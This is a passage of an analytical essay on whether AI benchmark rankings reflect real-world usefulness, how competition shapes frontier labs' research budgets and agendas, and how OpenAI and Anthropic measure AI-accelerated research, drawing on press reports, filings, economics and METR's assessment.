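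The two sides also measure task length differently. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's researchers know their own systems well, so a job they would call half an hour's work might count as several hours on METR's scale. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the ratios from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, so the real ratios are probably higher than 3 and 4 but much lower than 33 and 41.

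OpenAI's own data provide another check. According to the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The following estimates come from treating those ranges as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month.

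| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

These estimates are rough, especially at 80%, which is far outside the range of the two data points. But the October figure agrees with the 16 minutes in Naam's comparison, which suggests that his estimate of OpenAI's horizon is about right.

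The rate of growth depends heavily on which success rate one looks at. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index, against 14 in Epoch's estimate. With a doubling for every five points, horizons should have grown by a factor of between 3.1 and 3.8 from March to October. Growth at 50% success was not far below that, but at 80% there was hardly any, so both sides of the argument about benchmarks can find support in the same results.

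One possible explanation is that many failures at work have little to do with the length of the task. A researcher may leave something out of the request, or one of the agent's tools may break. If 15% of requests were impossible for reasons like these, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. On the Mythos curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 4 hours to 1 without any change in the model's ability. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but the size of that allowance is a matter of judgement.

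OpenAI's data also has weaknesses. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), the company explained that an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, that the human times are estimates, and that it left out cases with an uncertain outcome. A person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The success rates understate progress if researchers give better models harder work, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks not to give the models.

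Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. By broader field, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A manager could not decide which of these jobs to delegate from a single time horizon, whether it came from a benchmark or from real work.

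This comparison is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate what models can do unaided at work, but much weaker evidence against rankings. Hardt never claimed that scores carry over, and OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones both on the index and at work. To test whether rankings carry over, we would need several labs to publish success rates on comparable tasks, and then check whether the lab with the top-ranked model also gets the most useful work out of it. Google's 9 minutes and OpenAI's 16 can't be used for this test because the two companies gave their models different tasks.

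### More code, but not many more releases

Outside the labs, the test of progress is whether people who use better models produce more that others want. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied this for software, in research MIT Sloan described in September 2026. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Much of the extra code may have been worth little, but the gap could also arise if all of it was good. Developers also have to decide what to build, test the code and persuade others to accept their changes. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by 30%. Better models would then give smaller and smaller gains until they also help with the other 64%. The flat downloads are harder to explain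 this way, although users' attention may be limited however good the software is.

The study compares work with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether a model ranked first helps more than one ranked fifth. But it shows why a lab shouldn't infer a model's value to customers from its coding score. A model could double its score on a code-writing test and do almost nothing for a team that is waiting for someone to review the code.

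Other fields have little evidence of this kind. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a review of more than 500 studies of AI in medicine, in which nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. The same index found that models had reached 93% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test on which human experts scored 81.2%. The best systems scored below 20% on a benchmark that involves reproducing the results of whole astrophysics papers.

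### Was Claude better than its rank?

In January 2026, Yao Shunyu said that Claude might not top the coding leaderboards but that everyone knew it was among the most usable models. If he was right, Anthropic had improved its model in ways that users noticed but benchmarks didn't measure.

The evidence is thin. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* says that Claude remains a preferred choice among developers for coding, but offers no data. Anthropic's fast-growing revenue is consistent with the claim, but could also come from sales, pricing or habit. Stronger evidence would be a blind test in which developers used several models on their own projects for weeks and chose Claude more often than its scores predicted.

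By the autumn the claim had also become harder to test, because Claude was doing well in the rankings. In the figures Google published with Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 66.4% and came second on the Vals index. Newer benchmarks may have started to measure what users already liked about Claude, or Anthropic may have built a better model. If the first explanation is right, a ranking can be wrong for a while and then improve, which is more encouraging for benchmark designers than for a lab that has to choose what to work on now.

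### What newer tests repair

Companies that run benchmarks know about most of these problems, and Artificial Analysis tried to fix several of them in version 5.0 of its index. Five of the nine tests, which together carry 60% of the weight, are now private, so labs can't download the questions and train on them. The company has retired tests that were once standard, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Some of the current tests imitate office work. In AA-Briefcase, for example, a model produces files for 91 tasks, and a grader compares its results with those of other models on accuracy, analysis and presentation.

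Keeping test questions private reduces contamination, though perhaps not completely, since a lab that runs its own model could in principle see the questions when they arrive. It also makes errors in the test harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. If a private test had flaws in 16% of its tasks, its owner would have to find them, and low-ranked labs could not show that the test was at fault.

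Replacing tests solves saturation for a time, but a model's score on version 5.0 can't be compared directly with an older model's score on version 4. A lab's apparent progress therefore depends partly on which new tests the company chooses. Some researchers have proposed automating replacement by repeatedly collecting questions that current models get wrong. Hardt's group has proved that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

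Tests based on real work are the most promising change, because they bring what a benchmark measures closer to what customers pay for. They are also expensive, so they tend to be small. If a model passes 66% of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, its score has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, due to chance in which tasks were selected. The margin is smaller when two models attempt the same tasks, but a lead of two or three points still means little. Work-based tests also often need a model to judge the results, which brings back Hardt's third problem. And each task still comes with everything needed to do it, unlike many of the requests that go wrong at OpenAI.

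OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers a measure that doesn't depend on choosing tasks. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes that labs compare how well their models predict the next token in unseen text. OpenAI's measure of prediction error on its main dataset fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki points out that the benchmarks people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely saturated by GPT-4, whereas this measure has stayed informative since GPT-2.

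Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but notes that perplexity, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI developed reasoning models during that time, so perplexity would not have reflected one of the biggest advances in the field. A leaderboard based on it would reward better pretraining but not other improvements. Labs also divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare.

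Every available measure of progress leaves something out, so choosing one is itself a research decision. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." A lab that follows a public leaderboard leaves the choice of what to improve to the leaderboard's designers. That may be sensible for a lab that wants to sell a coding assistant, because the designers have thought a good deal about coding, but it is less sensible for one that hopes to solve continual learning. As Artificial Analysis describes them, none of the nine tests in its index measures whether a model keeps learning after its training ends, so a lab could solve that problem and gain nothing in the ranking.

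## What competition does to research budgets and agendas

If solving continual learning wouldn't move a lab up the rankings, the lab has a reason to assign its researchers and chips to something that would. Critics of the race think this is happening at most of the leading labs. Economists understand the incentive well, but outsiders know little about how labs divide their research budgets.

### When only one job is measured

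Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer hires someone to do two jobs but can easily measure the results of only one. Time spent on one job is taken from the other, so if the employer pays a bonus for the measured results, the worker does more of that job, partly by neglecting the other. A school that pays teachers for test scores will probably get more test practice and less teaching of whatever the test leaves out.

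When the neglected job matters enough, the employer does best to pay a small bonus or none, even if the measure is accurate. This works only if the worker will do a reasonable amount of both jobs for a flat salary, as people who like their work often will. A noisy measure is another reason for a small bonus, because the worker's pay then depends more on luck. Benchmarks can be noisy because, according to *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), random variation between training runs can swamp the gains researchers report.

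For an AI lab, investors and customers take the employer's place. They can see a model's rank within days of its release, but they can't see whether a team has made progress on an unsolved problem. Managers inside the lab face the same difficulty when they decide which team gets more chips.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates how strong the effect can be. A lab divides its effort between work on scores, s, and exploration, r, so that s + r = 1. It picks the split that maximises

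√s + λ√r

The square roots mean each extra bit of effort on a job adds less than the one before. λ is the credit the lab gets for exploration, relative to credit for scores. At the best split, the lab gains nothing by moving a little effort either way, so 1/(2√s) = λ/(2√r). This gives r/s = λ², and exploration's share of the total is λ²/(1 + λ²).

| Credit for exploration (λ) | Share of effort on exploration | Value lost if both jobs really matter equally |
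|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 17% |

If exploration counts for a fifth of its value in the rankings, the lab does one twenty-fifth as much exploration as score work. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real lab, and the exact figures depend on the use of square roots. With logarithms instead, exploration would get 17% of the lab's effort rather than 3.8%, but it would still lose effort whenever it counted for less.

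The last column may understate the harm. The square roots imply that the first few chips used for exploration are the most useful, so a lab that keeps a very small programme loses fairly little. But a project that needs a minimum amount of computing power to show anything would produce nothing with so few chips.

Defenders of competition can reply that a smaller share of a much bigger budget may be worth more. In the example, a lab that puts 3.8% of its effort into exploration does as much of it as a patient lab that puts in 50%, provided its budget is 13 times as large. Growth on that scale is plausible. Anthropic's spending on computing grew almost fourfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would grow 13-fold in a little under two years. But this argument holds only if competing for rank makes the budget grow, and a patient lab with rich backers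 could grow too.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested that an employer give the two jobs to different people, pay bonuses to those whose work it can measure, and leave the others on a salary. A lab could do this by setting up a separate research unit with its own budget, as Meta and Google both did years ago. This arrangement lasts only as long as the company leaves the unit's budget alone when the company's products fall behind.

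### Ten people's account of OpenAI

The most detailed account of this pressure at a leading lab is a February 2026 Financial Times report, reprinted in The Irish Times, in which ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT.

Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that in recent months, researchers who didn't work on language models had often been refused credits or given too few to find out whether an idea worked. By contrast, Liang says that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea can use the cluster without asking.

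The OpenAI teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives saw their work as less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. A former senior employee said the company was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but the people who did it always felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets."

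The best-known researcher to leave was Jerry Tworek, OpenAI's vice-president of research, who announced his departure on 5 January. According to the podcast Core Memory, which interviewed him days later, he had joined in 2019, when the company had about thirty employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* adds that he ran the reasoning team and belonged to the core group behind o1 and o3. He told colleagues that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI."

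Tworek wanted to work on continual learning. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders turned down his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought the existing language model architecture was more promising.

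So the Tworek case may have been an ordinary scientific disagreement. Every lab has to refuse some projects, and a chief scientist who thinks an idea won't work should refuse it whether or not Google has just released a better model. To blame competition, one would have to know that Pachocki would have approved the project if OpenAI had been comfortably ahead.

According to Core Memory, Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning project when it was still called Q*. That name became public in November 2023, in the middle of GPT-4's 352 days at the top of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI therefore developed its last new paradigm partly during the longest lead that any model has had, and refused Tworek's next idea when rivals were close behind or ahead. That fits the critics' theory, but these are only two projects, and they differed in much more than their timing.

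Two other departures in the report are weaker evidence about long-term research. Tom Cunningham suggested when he left the economics team that OpenAI was moving from impartial research to work that promoted the company. Andrea Vallone led research on how models should behave. Two people familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Neither complaint is about the search for a new paradigm, but both fit the multitask problem, since impartiality and users' wellbeing are harder to measure than the number of people who open the app.

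### Mark Chen's reply

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research remained central to the company and still took "the majority of our compute and investment". He said hundreds of projects, proposed by researchers rather than management, were exploring long-horizon questions beyond any single product. He added that OpenAI had never been more confident in its long-term plan to build an automated researcher.

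Chen's account deserves serious consideration. He can see the whole budget, and most of the ten people who spoke to the newspaper probably couldn't. Ten people are also a small group in a company of OpenAI's size, and they are self-selected, since researchers whose requests the company refused are more likely to talk to a journalist than those who got what they wanted.

Closing projects isn't always a sign of short-term thinking either. Tang Jie told the AGI-Next summit in January 2026 that in 2019 his laboratory was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, but it paused both and moved everyone to large language models (translation by ChinaTalk). A member of the graph team might well have complained about neglected research, but the laboratory was making a long-term bet that paid off.

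But Chen also had good reason to reassure researchers and investors, and he didn't say what he counts as long-term research. He described the share of computing power at one moment, while the employees described a change over time and the treatment of work outside language models. Both accounts could be true if most of the hundreds of projects were about language models.

A growing budget makes it even easier for both to be right. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If exploration's share fell by half while the total tripled, OpenAI would still spend 50% more on exploration than before. A researcher whose request was refused would notice the refusal but not the overall increase.

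### Where the computing power goes

Published accounts show that frontier labs spend far more on developing models than on running them for customers. Epoch AI pieced together a breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents the company had shown investors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) derives a breakdown for Anthropic from the filing.

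| | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion (26%) | $5 billion (74%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.02 billion (44%) | at least $1.20 billion (51%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion (27%) | at least $5.93 billion (66%) |

The rest of Anthropic's spending is an estimate of the cost of offering Claude for free. The OpenAI figures are less reliable because they come from September 2024 documents that relied on projections for the last months of the year.

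Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which serving customers crowds out research. Its revenue grew 14-fold in a year, and the share of its computing power that went to training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two-thirds. Anthropic says in the filing that customers wanted more computing power than it had. It mostly didn't take chips away from its researchers to meet that demand, though it presumably could have sold more by doing so.

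Anthropic may not have spent this money on long-term research, because research and development also includes training the next Claude and tuning it for a benchmark. Critics worry about how that two-thirds is split between work on the next model and work that may not prove useful for years.

Part of this spending goes to the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models, and basic research. On these figures, about two-thirds of OpenAI's total computing went to neither customers nor final training runs. If Chen counts all of that as long-term research, his claim of a "majority" is easily true.

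Counting everything except the final training run as long-term research would be far too generous. Two followers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), published their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research computing and 12.3% of Zhipu's. The rest went to the same mixture of experiments and data that OpenAI pays for. By that definition, Zhipu would be doing almost as much long-term research as OpenAI, relative to its research budget.

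Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about whether followers spend less on experiments, as one would expect given that they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Zhipu doesn't. The estimates are also uncertain, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training costs. Without that model, MiniMax's share would be around 12%, much like the other two.

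Chen's claim is harder to support under a narrower definition. The 2024 documents listed "training" and "research" separately. Research computing appeared as $1 billion, but OpenAI was spreading the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual spending at $2 billion, or 29% of all computing. Over three years, it would be $3 billion, or 38%. Neither share is a majority, even if all of it went to long-term work.

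Chen was speaking more than a year later, though, and the split between training and research may have changed by then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected its spending on research and development computing to grow to about $9 billion in 2025. People outside OpenAI also don't know where it draws the line between the two, and some of what it calls training may be large-scale tests of new ideas.

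OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing three or four years of figures for the computing power devoted to projects whose results it doesn't expect to use in its next two releases. The number of requests for credits it refused in each field would also help. An outside auditor could check the figures without revealing what the projects are.

Anthropic's 335-page filing describes computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but doesn't explain how the company divides it between training, research and customers. OpenAI's share listing may not provide this breakdown either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) says OpenAI has put the listing off until next year.

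Even with good figures, it would be hard to define long-term research. Chen's long-term goal is an automated researcher. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic presents much the same thing, AI that improves AI, as the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. This research is ambitious and may take years, so it counts as long-term, but both companies also need it to win the race and are pursuing it at the same time. Competition may therefore leave labs' long-term budgets intact while pushing every lab to spend them on the same idea.

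Tworek made a similar complaint in his Core Memory interview. According to The Decoder, he said that all the major labs were optimising the same transformer technology and selling products that barely differed. He was describing a narrow research agenda, which no breakdown of spending would show.

### Qwen, Meta and Google DeepMind

The clearest example of customer demand limiting research is Lin Junyang's Qwen team at Alibaba, which was using most of its computing power to meet delivery requirements in January 2026. Lin also thought that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power overall, according to ChinaTalk's translation.

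The two disadvantages multiply. Suppose that Qwen has one unit of computing power and can spare 20% of it for research, while an American lab has ten units and spares half. The American lab then has 25 times as much for research, although its total is only ten times as large. (Lin gave no percentages, so the 20% and the half are guesses.)

Lin's explanation was scarcity, and he didn't mention leaderboards. His team works closely with Alibaba Cloud, whose customers have varied needs, and had kept adding model sizes and languages as users asked for them. He also saw some benefit in scarcity, because he thought rich labs wasted chips on useless training runs while poor labs had to make their algorithms and hardware work well together. Such pressure produces efficiency rather than a new paradigm, though it can make experiments cheaper.

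Meta had the kind of separate research unit that Holmström and Milgrom's argument supports. It founded FAIR, its fundamental AI research laboratory, in 2013 under Yann LeCun. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and Axios reported that the cuts affected FAIR as well as product and infrastructure teams. Meta spared TBD Lab, the new group building its next large models. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, told staff in a memo that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make decisions and that each person would have more responsibility.

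Wang justified the cuts on grounds of speed and didn't say that fundamental research had stopped mattering. But Meta made them six months after the embarrassment over Llama 4, and it protected the team whose results the public would soon see. This is close to what the multitask argument predicts for a company that has fallen behind. Meta's later Muse models put it back among the labs that Google compares itself with, so the choice may well have achieved its aim, though nobody can measure what FAIR would have found with the people it lost.

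The main change reported at Google DeepMind was in what researchers could publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former research scientists and reported that the company had made it harder to release papers that might help competitors. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Some former staff also said that projects to improve Gemini increasingly got priority for data and computing power. Google DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish and contribute to wider research.

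Such a delay harms the field because other researchers can't build on results they haven't seen. Google published the transformer in 2017, and every lab in this debate has relied on it since. For the company itself, however, secrecy can make exploration more attractive. In the two-period example based on Manso's work, a lab stopped exploring when rivals could copy its breakthrough too quickly. A six-month wait slows the copying, so a company might pay for more long-term research.

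It could also cost the company researchers, since people who hope to return to a university need publications.

### How AI research narrowed

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, studied whether competition narrows research across the field, which reports from single companies can't show. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, searched archives, and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They used keywords to sort the papers into five approaches to machine learning, then estimated how fast researchers were publishing on each.

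The number of papers on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013, the year after a neural network won the ImageNet contest. The number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the rapidly growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, which gives high yields but reduces variety.

They think benchmarking was partly responsible. When a paper needs a record score to get into a good conference, a researcher's safest choice is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. A principal scientist at Apple described the same reasoning inside companies. Adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, he said, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is "really unpredictable."

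But their own history shows that benchmarks alone don't produce a monoculture. In DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of handwritten rules. It won decisively the next year, against a larger field. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", so the benchmark helped an unfashionable idea succeed despite expert opposition. Over the next 25 years of benchmarking, decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks each had periods of popularity.

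The field narrowed only after graphics chips and very large datasets arrived, which neural networks could use far better than competing methods. The companies that owned the data and the chips then had little reason to look for something else. Koch and Peterson describe all of these causes as working together, and their data can't separate them because they had no comparable field without benchmarks.

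Koch and Peterson also see the history of AI as a serious challenge to the belief that science needs undirected basic research. AI researchers had enormous freedom from the 1950s to the 1980s, when DARPA gave large grants to a few leading figures with little oversight. That period ended in disappointment and a collapse in funding. The dramatic progress came after researchers gave up much of that freedom and worked on tasks set by outsiders.

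Their results apply only partly to frontier labs. The data stop in 2018, before ChatGPT and reasoning models, and cover published papers, while labs do much of their work in secret. The Apple scientist's reasoning should apply even more strongly to a company with a release due in three months. But a frontier lab doesn't need a conference to accept its ideas, so it can pursue an unpopular one if its managers agree.

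### Ideas that have to wait

A narrow field can miss ideas that later prove useful. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, borrow the term "exaptation" from biology. In exaptation, a trait that evolved for one purpose becomes important for another. Some small jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals, for instance, later became part of the ear. Lotfi and colleagues argue that research ideas often work this way, and that benchmarks impose an "exaptation tax" by eliminating ideas before anyone discovers what they are good for.

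Supporters of long-term research can point to work whose importance was not obvious at first. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the method that trains neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. The LSTM, a neural network design published in 1997, attracted little attention for about a decade while support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the day, but it later powered voice assistants. In 2014, a reviewer thought the paper introducing generative adversarial networks might not be strong enough for the conference, but it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

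But every one of these ideas survived. Measuring the tax would require knowing which good ideas disappeared, and nobody has a list of them. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. The comparison is fair up to a point, but keeping a research programme alive costs money that could have paid for another one, so a lab still has to decide how much variety to fund.

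The paper makes an argument without new data, but it cites some relevant studies. One analysis of 65 million papers and patents found that small teams were more likely to disrupt a field, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. This supports Liang's view that exploration can start with a few people and very few chips. It is weaker support for the claim that large labs should change, because many small teams outside them might do enough exploration.

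Lotfi and colleagues are most worried about research on making AI safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. They argue that an image recognition test has right answers before anyone builds a model, but people still disagree about what "aligned" means. A field that races to raise a safety score may therefore be improving the wrong thing. Their remedies include separate tracks for papers that don't raise a score, some random selection among papers of similar quality, and longer funding. Most of these are for conferences and public funders, but a frontier lab could copy the longer funding or allot some of its computing power by lottery.

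Universities may also pursue ideas that companies neglect. Tang told the January summit that a year or two earlier, companies had ten thousand graphics chips while a university had one or none. He thought the difference might now be only tenfold, and said that professors were starting to work on new model designs and continual learning. If he is right, one lab's refusal to fund an idea matters less to the field than it did. Koch and Peterson are less hopeful, because academics have come to depend on companies for grants, data, models and computing power.

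### What biologists did under pressure

The numbers on how funding and competition affect research are firmer in biology. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, whose study supported the case for patience, compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the 1990s with 393 others who had won early-career prizes and relied mainly on ordinary government grants. Appointments then lasted five years, and scientists whom the institute dropped still got some money while they looked for other support.

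The researchers gave more weight to scientists in the comparison group whose earlier careers resembled those of the institute's scientists. They estimated that the programme led to 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The institute's scientists also published more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. This is consistent with their taking more risks, and makes it less likely that the institute had merely picked better people.

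It can't rule that out, though, and the institute's scientists also had more generous and flexible funding, so patience may not explain the whole result. The result applies best to how a lab treats individual research teams. But the biologists were already among the best in their fields, so a lab that gave everyone the same freedom should expect a smaller gain.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied racing more directly in *Race to the Bottom*. Structural biologists work out proteins' three-dimensional shapes and deposit them in the public Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality. Most of the credit goes to the team that publishes first. Hill and Stein used each protein's characteristics to estimate how important its structure was likely to be, before anyone had solved it.

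The more promising proteins attracted more competing teams, which finished faster but produced lower-quality structures. Competition therefore reduced quality most in the most promising projects. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971.

Difficult proteins might attract more teams and also lead to poorer work, which would produce the same pattern without any rushing. Hill and Stein checked this by studying research consortia whose scientists depended less on publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker there, which suggests that racing caused most of the problem.

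This is good evidence that competition makes people rush in a field where everyone knows roughly how to do the work. It is weaker evidence on whether competition stops them from trying something new, since the biologists were using established methods. AI labs can also fix a rushed model with an update a few weeks later, whereas a published structure may stay in the database uncorrected for years. The findings on consortia are more useful to a lab's managers. Consortium scientists worked on the same kind of problem as others in their field, but did more careful work because their jobs didn't depend on coming first.

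## Does improving today's models lead to the long-term goal?

Competition does little harm to long-term research if work on the next model also leads to the long-term goal. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly think it does. Their researchers use each model to help build the next, and they expect models to eventually do much of the research. On this view, a lab that sells a better coding tool this year is also closer to an automated researcher.

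Others think today's models lack something that steady improvement won't supply. If they are right, a lab could climb every leaderboard and still need an idea that nobody has had. Some hold a middle view, that current models can't become general intelligence but could help people find what is missing.

### How the labs count automated research

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

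The definition sets no minimum success rate for the intern. On tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded 35% of the time in October. Extending the curve fitted earlier to the October results gives a success rate of about 17% for a task of three working days. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but "can carry out" clearly doesn't require the intern to succeed most of the time.

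OpenAI also measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, but before June they ran for less time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers it could replace. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had more computing power by then, so the record isn't due to agents alone. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

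Anthropic measures the share of its work that AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. It rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

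Each company evaluated itself using a measure it designed. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders can't compare the two companies' figures, because one company counts hours and successful tasks and the other counts shares of work.

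The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. As with software releases, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. If the 26% took no time at all, research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from work in which people are still closely involved. If AI helped with 90% of the work and the remaining tenth took as long as before, the 90% would have to go 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace. Even if the 90% took no time, the overall pace would be only ten times as fast.

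### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, which developed the time horizon measure, provided better evidence on speed on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

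METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff reported much larger effects in informal Slack polls, where people using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

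This finding is more recent than Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

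The September card and METR's report can both be right. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling. The uncertainty is much larger than that gap, so little should depend on whether AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace.

Anthropic seems to have publicly understated how much AI is speeding up its research, although a company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate its progress. Its public risk report in August said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR said the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,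 research group says*. In May, METR had also criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report, which relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

However, independent scrutiny has not made the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would be commercially harmful and would show rivals how to go faster. He accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promises Anthropic's own analysis.

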